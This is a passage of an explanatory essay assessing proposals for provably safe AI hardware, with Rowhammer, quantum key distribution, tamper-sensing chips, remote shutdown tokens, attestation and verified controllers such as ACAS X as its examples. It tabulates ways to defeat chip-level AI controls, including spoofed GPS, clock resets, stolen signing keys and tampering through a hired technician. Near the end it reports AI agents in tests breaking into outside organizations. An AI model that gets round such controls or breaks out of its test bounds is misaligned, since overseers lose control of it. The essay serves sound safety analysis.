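In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel found bit flips in 110 of 129 memory modules, including every module they tested that was made in 2012 or 2013. Manufacturers then built countermeasures into their next generation of memory, DDR4, but in 2021 researchers led by a group at ETH Zurich still produced flips in all 40 DDR4 modules they tested. In 2025, ETH Zurich and Google researchers did the same with all 15 of the newer DDR5 modules they tested, all from one large manufacturer, SK Hynix. These samples weren't random, so they don't give the share of faulty memory in the world, but they show that two rounds of repairs failed to make the simple model true.

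AI systems are exposed as well. Also in 2025, University of Toronto researchers flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a graphics processor used to run neural networks. Changing one bit in a network's weights reduced its accuracy at recognising images from 80 percent to less than 1 percent. The researchers saw no flips on two other Nvidia processors. Nvidia advised users to switch on error correction, which the researchers found could slow a network by up to 10 percent and takes up about 6 percent of the memory.

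To prevent bit flips, Omohundro proposes a formal model of the memory's electrodynamics that could be used to prove which patterns of use cause them. AI systems would then rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns. Nobody has such a model for commercial memory. Even if someone built one, the proof would depend on the dimensions and materials each manufacturer uses, and on how these vary from chip to chip.

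A less demanding option is to count how often each row of memory is used. An extension to the DDR5 standard, published in 2024, lets a chip do this and refresh the neighbours of a heavily used row before they lose too much charge. Suppose tests show that a cell survives as long as the rows near it receive fewer than 4,800 uses in total between refreshes. (In 2020, researchers measured about that number for the weakest chips they tested, down from 139,000 in 2014.) If the two rows on each side can disturb the cell and the chip acts after 1,000 uses of any row, those four rows receive at most 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 uses between refreshes. The cell is then safe whatever program is running, and the proof needs no theory of how the disturbance works. In simulations, counting slows programs by about 10 percent on average. The ETH Zurich and Google researchers found that refreshing memory three times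 as often also stopped the flips in their tests and slowed programs by 8.4 percent.

The counting proof depends on the figure of 4,800, which is uncertain. In 2023, researchers showed that the time a row stays in use also matters, and that in extreme cases a single long use could flip a bit. A proof that only counts uses would have missed this. In 2025, Ataberk Olgun and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported that one row's tolerance can vary over time by a factor of up to 3.5, and that its lowest value may appear only after tens of thousands of measurements. If the 4,800 was measured when the row's tolerance was at its highest, the true minimum might be about 1,370. The chip would then have to act after 342 uses and would spend more of its time refreshing.

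### Quantum key distribution

The Rowhammer proofs started from an idealised computer. *Quantum key distribution* starts from a law of physics, which makes it a harder test for the claim that such laws can provide security. It lets two people create a shared secret key over a line on which anybody may listen. Charles Bennett, who also showed how to compute without erasing, invented the first version with Gilles Brassard in 1984. It has four steps:

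1. The sender encodes random bits in single photons, each time choosing at random between two codes. One code uses vertical and horizontal polarisation, the other uses the two diagonals.
2. The receiver measures each photon in a randomly chosen code. The right code gives the bit and the wrong code gives a random result.
3. The two announce which codes they used, but not the results, and discard the photons for which their codes differed.
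4. They compare a sample of the remaining bits.

An eavesdropper doesn't know which of the two codes a photon uses, and quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown photon to try both. An eavesdropper who measures every photon and sends on a replacement picks the wrong code half the time, and the receiver then gets the wrong bit half the time, so about a quarter of the compared bits disagree. If the sender and receiver compare 100 bits, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. Complete proofs also account for ordinary noise on the line and bound what an eavesdropper can learn with any measurement that quantum mechanics permits.

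The proof also assumed that the receiver's detectors respond to single photons as the theory describes, whatever else arrives on the line. In 2010, Lars Lydersen, Vadim Makarov and colleagues showed that this was false for both commercial systems they tested, from ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies. An outsider could control what the detectors registered, so the expected disagreements never appeared. A year later, researchers eavesdropped on a 290-metre link at the National University of Singapore and obtained the whole key without the two users noticing.

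Two systems are a small sample, and manufacturers have since added countermeasures. But the detectors weren't an isolated oversight. In work published in 2024, Makarov and colleagues looked for every gap between the equipment and the proof while preparing a newer commercial system for certification, and they had to change the design to close the most serious ones. The US National Security Agency doesn't recommend the technology for protecting government secrets, partly because real systems are only as secure as their hardware and engineering, and so lack the unconditional security that people attribute to the laws of physics.

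### Protocols that assume less about the equipment

Besides making the detectors match the proof, researchers can look for a proof that doesn't depend on them. In 2012, Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi proposed that both users send photons to a station in the middle, which does all the measuring. The method is designed to be secure even if an eavesdropper runs the station, because its announcements reveal only how the users' two bits are related. This removes every assumption about detectors, though the users still have to trust their light sources. By 2016, a Chinese team had used the method over 404 kilometres of fibre, but at that distance it produced about one bit of key per hour.

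*Device-independent* protocols also drop the assumptions about the sources. They treat each user's equipment as a sealed box that receives a question and gives an answer, each 0 or 1. The boxes win a round if their answers match, except when both questions are 1, when the answers must differ.

Suppose the boxes can't communicate and each has its answers prepared in advance. Let A₀ and A₁ be the first box's answers to the two questions, and B₀ and B₁ the second box's. To win every time they would need

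A₀ = B₀, A₀ = B₁, A₁ = B₀ and A₁ ≠ B₁.

The three equalities make all four answers the same, which contradicts the last condition. Prepared answers can therefore win at most three of the four combinations, or 75 percent of rounds with random questions. Boxes that share entangled particles can win up to about 85 percent, because measurements of those particles are linked in a way that prepared answers can't imitate. If two boxes win 80 percent over many rounds, their answers can't all have existed beforehand, so no eavesdropper can hold a complete list of them. A higher score puts a tighter limit on how much anyone else can know about the answers. The argument doesn't depend on how the boxes work, and the users can measure the score themselves.

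A high score is hard to achieve because particles get lost, and a box without its particle has to answer without a measurement. In the standard version, the score drops to 75 percent or lower once each side loses more than about 17 percent of its particles, and long fibres lose far more than that. Experimenters therefore store the entanglement in single atoms or ions and start a round only after a signal confirms that the link has worked.

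An Oxford-led team did this in 2022 with two ions about 2 metres apart. The boxes won about 83 percent of their rounds and produced a key of 95,628 bits, just under 12 kilobytes, in roughly eight hours. In 2026, a Chinese team reported results with single atoms connected by 11 kilometres of fibre. They prepared 1.2 million entangled pairs in 624 hours and estimated that they could extract 0.112 secret bits per pair, or about 134,000 bits in 26 days. That is one bit every 17 seconds. At 100 kilometres, the quality was only high enough to show that a key would be possible after a very long run. Conventional systems, whose security depends on trusting the detectors, have produced more than 10 million bits per second over short fibres, over a hundred million times the 11-kilometre rate.

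Users still have to trust that the questions are random, that the computers processing the answers follow the protocol, and that neither box sends its answers out of the room. A hidden radio transmitter would defeat the protocol while the boxes went on winning 83 percent of their rounds. Reusing the boxes is also risky because, as Jonathan Barrett, Roger Colbeck and Adrian Kent pointed out in 2013, a malicious box could store an old key and leak it through the public messages of a later session.

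## Can hardware make a rule as binding as a law of physics?

Tegmark and Omohundro compare the guarantees of their proposed hardware to laws of physics because a compliant chip cannot run a forbidden program, just as a perpetual motion machine cannot run in our universe. These guarantees have a condition similar to the one for sharing a key through sealed quantum boxes, where two people can trust the key only while nothing in the boxes sends the boxes' answers out of the room.

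A video game shows how a rule could bind software as tightly as a law of physics. In Super Mario World, Mario can't normally walk through a solid wall, and to anyone inside the game that would look like a law of nature. But the game's code has bugs, and in 2016 a player known as SethBling exploited them, using only the controllers, to make it run another game, Flappy Bird. A proof that the code was correct would have ruled this out, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone from swapping the cartridge. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware has to prevent both bugs and physical tampering.

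### One program, from arrival to execution

Suppose a data centre rents out AI chips, and a customer's program may write only to its own 1,000 memory slots, numbered 0 to 999. Without this rule, one customer could overwrite another's data.

The program arrives as *proof-carrying code*, a technique that George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 1996. A small checker on the chip reads the program and derives a mathematical condition which, if true, means that the program obeys the rule. Suppose the program writes *n* numbers starting at slot 200, and the customer chooses *n* while it runs. The program then has to begin with a test that stops it if *n* is above 800. The condition is

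if *n* ≤ 800, then 200 + *n* ≤ 1,000,

which holds for every *n*. The author of the program supplies a proof of this condition, and the checker confirms that the proof is valid.

The chip can check a program without information about who wrote it or whether anybody altered it on the way. If someone changes the 800 to 801, the condition is false for *n* = 801, so no proof of it exists and the program doesn't run. A harmless change might also invalidate the old proof, but then the chip only rejects a safe program. Necula and Lee tried the method on small programs that filter network traffic. Each proof took a few milliseconds to check, and the programs then needed no further safety checks.

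The result of the check also has to control what the chip does. The checker therefore runs on a protected processor that holds a secret key, and the rest of the chip starts a program only after receiving an authorization made with that key. No instruction available to ordinary programs can read the key. An attacker could try to guess it, but physics makes that hopeless. A 256-bit key takes 2²⁵⁵ guesses on average. If each guess erases at least one bit at room temperature, Landauer's limit puts the energy needed at about 1.7 × 10⁵⁶ joules, which the Sun would take some 10²² years to emit. (A reversible computer could in principle escape this limit, and nobody has proved that the usual authorization methods have no mathematical shortcut.)

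Reaching the key physically is much easier. To prevent this, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. If the readings indicate tampering, the device erases the key, a step engineers call *zeroisation*, and the chip can no longer authorize anything.

But erasing the key stops a forbidden program only if the program needs the key. An intruder who rewires the main circuits to ignore the authorization could run anything on them, just as someone could wire the drone's motors directly to its battery. One remedy is to make the key necessary for useful work. For example, the chips in a cluster could exchange data only in encrypted form. A chip whose key had been erased could still compute, but it couldn't join 10,000 others to train a large model.

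### Rules for AI chips

Tegmark and Omohundro list several rules that such hardware could enforce on AI chips. Each depends on something besides the checker.

| Rule | How it would work | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Location limit | The chip runs only where a built-in GPS receiver places it in a permitted area | False satellite signals |
| Expiry | A program stops running after a set date | Someone slowing or resetting the chip's clock |
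| Throttling | The chip needs a steady supply of digital tokens | Someone stealing the key that signs the tokens |
| Remote shutdown | The tokens expire quickly, so the chip stops when the supply stops | The same theft, or a large stock of unused tokens |

False GPS signals can defeat the location limit, because ordinary GPS signals carry no proof of where they come from. Ships and aircraft often receive false ones. Timing how long a chip takes to answer a message avoids this problem, because no signal can travel faster than light.

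Tegmark and Omohundro credit the throttling idea to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Chips stop when they run out of tokens, so shutdown doesn't require a command to get through, and jamming the network would only make the chips stop sooner. Suppose each token allows one chip to perform 6 × 10²⁰ operations, about a week's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the issuer stops sending tokens to a cluster of 10,000 chips, and no chip has more than one left, the cluster can perform at most 6 × 10²⁴ more operations. That is 6 percent of the revoked US order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

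The same property makes the shutdown dangerous to depend on, because an attacker who blocks the tokens could disable the chips in every hospital and power company that uses them. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that chips shouldn't have kill switches because hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Tegmark and Omohundro also warn that features that disable hardware could be used to deny service. Requiring several independent issuers to agree before the tokens stop could limit the damage, but shutting down a dangerous AI would then take longer.

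### What exists so far

The software part of the proposal is furthest along. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. It has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. The US defence research agency DARPA later had professional hackers attack an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. They started with control of one part of its computer but couldn't break out to affect the flight. This is good evidence that a proved barrier can contain a capable human attacker. But the proof assumes that the hardware works as specified, and Rowhammer can make that assumption false.

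In *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (2022), Anish Athalye, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT verified both the software and the digital circuits of three simple security devices, including one that generates login codes. Their proofs show that the signals on a device's wires reveal nothing beyond what the specification allows, even through their timing. This is probably the closest anyone has come to provably compliant hardware. But the proofs treat the wires as carrying only 0s and 1s, so they don't cover an attacker who measures the power the device draws or cuts it open.

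Apple builds secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside ordinary processors, into its phones and watches, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia offer related protection in data centres. An Nvidia H100 can run a customer's work in a protected mode and sign a statement about the software it is running. In the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro said he wants hardware similar to Apple's enclave but with "provably effective tamper sensing". Another commenter said current enclaves are good enough mainly because their users are unlikely to face a truly determined adversary.

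The most detailed plan for AI chips is a three-part study that ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a *guarantee processor* to each chip to monitor how the chip is used and check that it follows the agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect the chip and the processor from tampering. The guarantees are "flexible" because the rules could change without anybody replacing the chip. David Dalrymple, who led the 2024 framework paper, is a co-author.

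Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares ways to build this. The cheapest changes only the chip's built-in software. Others retrofit existing chips, for instance by having the network controller do the checking. In the most thorough design, the *interlock*, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor. An interlock is harder to bypass than a monitor that only observes, but it has to be built into the machine. These are designs, and they include no proof that the enclosure would detect every intrusion.

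Companies and legislators have taken up more modest measures. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software, which customers could choose to install, that could show which country a chip is in. In May 2025, US legislators introduced the Chip Security Act. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require a way to verify the location of export-controlled AI chips. Exporters would also have to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. Such a measure could make smuggling harder, but its requirements fall far short of a proof.

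Goldhaber and Omohundro's 2024 post *Provably Safe AI* lists provable hardware among its future projects, along with a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. The lock is a good test because it is small and the attack is easy to define. Zac Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that nobody would build such a lock by the end of 2026. At 10 to 1, he would need about a 91% chance of being right to break even on average. He expected that nobody would try, or that the lock would fail in design, in manufacture or when someone tried to pick it. Goldhaber replied that he would like to take the bet.

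### What physics supplies and what sensors must supply

Tegmark and Omohundro would like proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack. Such proofs could start from the fact that an intruder who drills into the enclosure or shines light on a circuit has to spend energy and change something inside.

But the change can be extremely small. An infrared photon that can pass through silicon carries about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. An H100 drawing 700 watts gives off that much energy as heat in less than 10⁻²¹ seconds. So although the photon's energy must go somewhere, the laws of physics don't guarantee that anyone can notice it.

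A working chip draws varying amounts of power and emits weak radio waves, and an eavesdropper may be able to learn something about the key by measuring either from outside the enclosure. The internal sensors would not detect this, so the enclosure has to block or disguise these signals as well as detect drilling.

Even when an intrusion does disturb the inside, engineers have to choose how sensitive the alarm should be. Suppose 100,000 chips each take one sensor reading per second. The readings vary randomly around their normal value in a bell curve, whose standard deviation we call one unit. A careful intruder raises the readings by 3 units for an hour.

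| Alarm goes off at | False alarms per year among 100,000 chips | Chance of detecting the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units | about 3,100 | 99 percent |
| 7 units | about 4 | 11 percent |

If every alarm erases a key, the more sensitive setting disables thousands of honest owners' chips a year, and the less sensitive one misses most intruders of this kind. Averaging 100 readings would cut the noise to a tenth, if the errors are independent, so a disturbance of 3 units would stand out clearly. But the device also has to tolerate slow shifts in the readings caused by temperature and ageing. If it lets its normal value drift by 1 unit a day, an intruder could raise the readings by 3 units over three days without setting off an alarm.

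Experiments show the same gap between ideal and working conditions. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022), Paul Staat and colleagues filled a metal case with radio waves and detected tampering by looking for changes in how the waves travelled. Under ideal conditions they could detect a needle 0.1 millimetres thick. In a running server, where fans and changing temperatures also disturb the waves, a needle had to be roughly ten times thicker to be detected. A guarantee for that server could cover only needles above a stated size.

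The device must also erase the key before an intruder reaches it. If the sensors surround the key at a distance of 5 millimetres and erasing takes 1 millisecond, the device is safe from anything that moves inwards at less than 5 metres per second. That includes a hand drill but not a bullet, which is much faster. The only physical limit on an intruder's speed is the speed of light, which is 300 kilometres per millisecond.

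An engineer can avoid part of this race by keeping the key in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. But such memory can hold its contents for longer when it is very cold, so the design needs a temperature sensor that responds before the memory gets too cold, and the proof needs measurements of how long the memory keeps its contents. These facts come from tests on a particular device, and the proof could be wrong for a different manufacturer's memory.

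### How tamper-resistant devices have fared

Independent researchers have tested many such devices, with mostly discouraging results. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos, and later at Argonne National Laboratory, studied more than 200 kinds of seals that are supposed to show whether someone has opened a container, and found ways, mostly quick and cheap, to defeat all of them. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson at Cambridge found that two widely used terminals for entering bank card PINs did not adequately protect card details and PINs, although both had passed official security evaluations.

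The IBM 4758, a processor that banks used to protect their keys, did better against physical attack. Its sensor-filled enclosure erased the keys if someone broke in, and it earned the highest rating in the US government's standard. There is no well-known case of anyone getting through the enclosure. But in 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge showed that an insider could extract keys through a flaw in the banking software IBM supplied for the device, using only commands it was designed to accept. Formal proof could plausibly have found that flaw, since it was in the software's rules rather than the hardware. The enclosure held up better than the software, even though it is harder to prove things about.

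Enclaves in ordinary processors have fared worse. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack on the newest server enclaves from Intel and AMD. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys that the processors use to prove they are genuine. They could then undermine the protection for Nvidia's AI chips, which relies partly on those processors. The attacker needed physical access to the server and control of its software.

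Intel and AMD don't promise protection against this sort of physical access. That limit is reasonable for a company renting computers from a provider it mostly trusts, but it makes the protection inadequate for a rule that has to bind the data centre's owner, who has constant physical access. The designers of a treaty that limits training, for example, must assume that the owner is the attacker.

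Published failures give a biased picture because researchers rarely publish papers about devices they failed to open. They also show only that particular products fell short, and most of those products were designed to keep costs down. A better enclosure could cost much more and still be cheap compared with an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Still, the failures show that passing an official evaluation is weak evidence that a device will resist a determined attacker, and a very capable AI might be more determined than any of these researchers.

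### A rule that needs a shield

The engineers are trying to build what the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in *The Dappled World* (1999), calls a *nomological machine*, a sufficiently stable arrangement of parts, in a sufficiently stable environment, that keeps producing regular behavior. A coin falling through a tube obeys a simple law, but only after somebody has built the tube and pumped out the air. In practice, physicists can't write down a law that describes how a banknote blows across a windy square.

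The compliant chip fits this description closely. Its parts are the checker, the protected key and the circuits that wait for authorization. The enclosure is the shield, and the regularity is that only programs with a valid proof run. If an intruder gets through the enclosure unnoticed, the parts still obey the laws of physics, but the chip may run programs without a valid proof.

Unlike a rule enforced by hardware, energy conservation needs no shield against tampering. An intruder who opens a battery can't create energy with it, whatever tools they use. This difference is the main weakness in Tegmark and Omohundro's comparison of hardware rules to physical laws. The comparison holds for a program that can act only through the chip's instructions, but an AI that can also pay a technician or direct a robot can tamper with the shield.

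Cartwright also doubts that the laws of physics themselves hold everywhere, and suspects that we have reason to believe them only where something like a nomological machine is operating. If she is right, a hardware rule and a law of physics differ less than they seem to. Most physicists would disagree, and Carroll's argument about the everyday world depends on the same theory applying to both the coin and the banknote. The conclusion about the chip holds either way, because both sides accept that an engineered regularity depends on its shielding.

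Test environments for AI agents need shielding as well. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (METR, *Brief independent investigation*, August 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Nobody has reported that a formal guarantee covered any of these environments, so the cases are evidence against assuming that an environment is isolated because its operators meant it to be, rather than against proof as a method. A proof that a firewall follows its settings would not have helped if the settings were wrong, so the proof would also have to cover the settings and every other route out of the test.

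### Is this the machine in the proof?

Even a perfect proof about a chip applies only to chips built as the proof describes. Dickson, who raised this problem for DNA synthesis machines, concluded that guarantees about physical machines would require intensive, continuous inspections. He thought AI companies were unlikely to agree to these, and that even if they did, giving inspectors full access would create new security risks. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because the user sees only text that arrives over the internet and can't inspect the computer that produced it.

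Omohundro didn't answer this point directly, but his answer can be pieced together from two other places. His 2023 paper with Tegmark had already discussed chips with hidden flaws, citing a demonstration in which a rarely used instruction gradually charges a tiny added component until a backdoor opens. They proposed protecting the factory and keeping a record of the chip's *provenance*, meaning everything that has happened to it since it was made. They also proposed "Design for Transparency", building hardware so that inspectors can find dangerous flaws with provably high confidence. When discussing the ship that hit the Baltimore bridge, Omohundro suggested trustworthy records of each component's manufacture, later history and maintenance.

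Provenance records solve part of the problem. If each factory and shipper signs an entry, and nobody can alter old entries, a buyer can check that a chip's recorded history is complete and unchanged. But a signature shows only who made the entry. If a factory worker adds a component and signs for an unmodified chip, the record will pass the buyer's check even though it is false. Sensors could replace the worker's report, but someone would then have to establish that the sensors were sound when installed.

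Inspectors can compare a finished chip with its design. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Endres Puschner and colleagues compared electron microscope photographs of four chips with the chips' design files. One group had made 40 small changes to the designs, and another group found 37 of them. The three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, made with 28-nanometre technology. The result is encouraging, but current AI chips pack their transistors much more densely. The method also destroys the chip, because it requires grinding it down.

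A buyer can therefore inspect only a sample. Suppose 100,000 chips arrive and inspectors destroy 300 chosen at random, with a method that never misses a change. If 1 percent of the chips have been altered, the chance that all 300 are clean is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent.

Sampling is thus a good defence against a factory that alters many chips. But if an attacker alters only 10 of the 100,000, the inspectors miss all of them about 97 percent of the time. Whether 10 chips matter depends on the rule. They are too few to train a large model, but one altered chip could leak a secret key.

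Inspecting the sample also reveals nothing about a chip after delivery, or about one that a user reaches only over a network. To check such chips, engineers use *remote attestation*. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and publishes a matching key. The chip signs a statement about the software it is running, and the user checks the signature with the published key. This answers part of Dickson's worry about chatbots, because the user no longer has to trust the operator about what is running. But the signature only proves that somebody has the chip's key. An owner who extracted it, as the TEE.fail researchers did with server processors, could sign statements for a machine that breaks the rules. A distant user therefore has to rely on the sensors that guard the key.

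## Can simplified models of the surroundings give guarantees that are true and useful?

Even if the sensors work and a distant user can be sure that the chip is genuine, the chip accepts or rejects an action based on a proof about the world outside it, and somebody has to describe that world. Conservation laws describe too little of it, and nobody can simulate it from fundamental physics. Engineers usually work between these extremes by putting bounds on what the surroundings can do and proving that the system is safe whatever happens within those bounds.

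### Stopping a car

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second when its computer applies the brakes. The engineer doesn't know exactly how well the tyres will grip, but assumes that the car slows by at least 5 metres per second squared. If that assumption holds, the car stops within 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres.

The *reachable set* contains every state the car could get into under that assumption. If *x* is the distance travelled since braking began and *v* is the speed, it contains the combinations for which

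*v*² ≤ 400 − 10*x*.

After 30 metres, for example, the car is moving at 10 metres per second or less. In every state in the set, the car has travelled 40 metres or less, so it can't hit a wall at 45 metres. The proof covers infinitely many ways of stopping, including ones where the tyres grip unevenly.

Reachable sets are often too complicated to calculate exactly, so engineers use an *over-approximation*, a simplified model that allows everything the real system can do, and usually more. For the car, the model could include only the facts that it travels at most 40 metres and never exceeds 20 metres per second. This model allows some impossible states, such as a car still doing 20 metres per second after 39 metres. It is still enough to prove that the car misses the wall, but not that the car passes a crossing 30 metres away at 10 metres per second or less, although that is true. Anything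 proved from an over-approximation is true of the real system, as long as the model contains everything the system can do, but some true claims can't be proved from it.

On a wet road, the car may not stop in time. If the tyres allow only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 67 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 11 metres per second. As with the drone's tailwind, the algebra was correct, but the model didn't match the actual conditions.

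On a real road, the bounds also have to cover other people's behavior. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* discusses RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety), a set of formal driving rules. A car provably doesn't cause accidents if it follows these rules, its sensors are correct, other drivers obey the law and no pedestrian jumps out in front of it. The specification had to be weakened from "never collides" to "never causes a collision" because no believable assumption about other drivers rules out one of them ramming the car.

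### Keeping aircraft apart

The method has also worked on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. Its designers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and a computer worked out which instruction best balanced avoiding collisions against disturbing pilots unnecessarily. The results are stored in two tables with about 39 million entries in total, which the system looks up in flight.

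To check this table, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out *safe regions*, the positions and speeds from which following a given instruction can't lead to a near collision. A near collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. The researchers proved that the regions were safe using KeYmaera, software for proofs about systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and then compared the regions with the instructions in the table.

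The safe regions come from a reachable set. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, by the same team, explains that the method follows every path the aircraft could take and marks all the space in which another aircraft would be too close. Anything outside that space is safe.

The assumption about the pilot makes a large difference. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at the same height, closing at 800 knots (412 metres per second), and one pilot gets an ACAS X instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g* or more. At a quarter of *g*, the climbing aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach the required climb rate and gains 12 metres. It takes another 2.4 seconds to gain the remaining 18 of the 30 metres it needs. The two aircraft close by 2.3 kilometres over both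 stages, so with the 152-metre margin the instruction is safe if they start at least 2.4 kilometres apart.

But pilots don't react instantly, so the model allows 5 seconds, during which the aircraft may accelerate up or down at as much as a third of *g*. In the worst case, the aircraft is then 41 metres lower and descending at 16 metres per second, and it needs almost 25 more seconds to climb to 30 metres above its original height.

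| What the pilot does first | Distance at which the climb instruction is provably safe |
|---|---|
| Reacts at once | 2.4 km |
| Flies level for 5 seconds | 4.5 km |
| Dives as hard as the model allows for 5 seconds | 12.4 km |

Few pilots would dive when told to climb. A proof that allows for those who would is more likely to hold in a real cockpit, but it also rules out many instructions that would have worked.

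The comparison found parts of the table that were provably safe. It also found counterexamples, situations in which following the table's instruction could lead to a near collision. Jeannin and colleagues passed these to the developers while the design could still change, which was probably the most useful result of the proof. Some of the counterexamples weren't real dangers, because the model rejects any instruction that isn't safe for the whole future, even if ACAS X would have corrected it a few seconds later. A longer paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, extends the proofs to cover these follow-up instructions. The comparison in the 2015 paper also starts from the table's grid points, but in flight the system blends the values of neighbouring points, so agreement at the grid points doesn't guarantee safety between them.

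The assumptions are fairly strong. The proof assumes that ACAS X has perfect data on the positions and speeds of both aircraft, that neither aircraft turns, and that the other one keeps a constant speed and direction. That excludes an aircraft whose own collision-avoidance system might tell its pilot to climb or descend. The proof also assumes that the pilot obeys the system. It wouldn't cover a case like the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, where a pilot followed an air traffic controller whose orders conflicted with those of the older system, TCAS.

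The theorem itself has held up well. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), a paper on reusing proofs when a model changes, uses it as a test case. The original proof described the safe region by a condition on every future moment. The 2026 paper shows that safety also follows easily for an equivalent formula that a computer can evaluate directly, as is needed to check millions of table entries.

### Controllers that learned what to do

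Jeannin and colleagues suggest that their approach could be reused for systems based on machine learning. A neural network is harder to check than a table because it has no list of entries to go through. One can instead calculate bounds on its output for a whole range of inputs, but these bounds easily become too wide, as they did for Omohundro's *x* − *x*. Consider a tiny network that computes

max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1).

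If *x* lies between 0 and 2, the output always lies between 0 and 1. Bounding the two terms separately gives 0 to 2 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second, which is subtracted, so the output appears to range from −1 to 2. That is three times as wide as the true range. If the same thing happened at each of ten layers, the final range would be about 59,000 times too wide. More careful methods exist, but Omohundro, commenting under a 2025 defence of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, agreed that this approach isn't likely to be practical for the transformers behind current chatbots.

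The alternative is to leave the network alone and put a guard between it and the machine. For the car, let *d* be the distance to the wall and define the margin

*h* = *d* − *v*²/10,

which is the distance left over if the car brakes now. The car can stop in time as long as *h* isn't negative. The guard limits how fast the margin may shrink, for instance to *h* metres per second. At 20 metres per second and 60 metres from the wall, the margin is 20 metres, and driving on at a steady speed uses up exactly 20 metres per second, so the guard allows it. If the car were still going at that speed 50 metres from the wall, the guard would make it brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more, and at 40 metres it would demand the full 5. When the margin reaches zero it can't shrink at all, so it never becomes negative. Engineers call a margin with a rule like this a *control barrier function*.

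The proof holds whether the driver is a person, a neural network or a random number generator, as long as the guard can override the driver's commands and the brakes perform as the model assumes. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions to the VISTA F-16, a fighter jet converted for flight research. Software trained by machine learning had already flown this jet in mock dogfights in 2023. The clearest recent result for a learned controller is probably still the robot of Zanella and colleagues, also from 2026, which had an energy limit that held regardless of what its trained network had learned. In both cases the guarantee requires a model of how the machine responds physically, but no model of the network.

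### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues generalise this approach. In their framework, a system needs a world model, a safety specification and a *verifier*, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification within the world model. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, if possible by over-approximation. They rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

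| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions are hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Cause-and-effect models generated by machine learning and tested against models that people made |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physics |
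| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

Level 5 suits pure computation, such as a program that must return a list in alphabetical order. It can't guarantee braking, because some possible worlds have no friction. Level 4 is hard to reach because nobody can derive the behavior of steel or water from fundamental theory. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models, like those engineers use for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That seems generous, since most such models rely on measurements. The car's braking rate comes from road tests, so it fits level 3 better by their own definitions. One system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

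The verifier has levels from 0 to 10. The lowest levels are ordinary testing. At levels 6 and 7, an automated search would eventually cover every case if it ran forever. Level 8 also requires knowing how much the search has missed when it stops. Level 9 requires a proven upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

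A proof at level 9 or 10 is still only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy is proven safe for *n* steps, they say we should believe that it is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This formula gives a useful guarantee over long periods only if ε is very small. If each step lasts a second and ε is one in a million, the system is safe for an hour with a probability of at least 99.6 percent. For a year, the guaranteed probability is only about 2 in 100 trillion. To guarantee 99 percent for a year, ε has to be below about 3 in 10 billion. Establishing that by observation alone, with 95 percent confidence, would require watching the model for about 300 years, or 300 copies for one year, without seeing an error. The formula gives a lower limit, and a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, so the real system may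 be much safer than the formula can guarantee.

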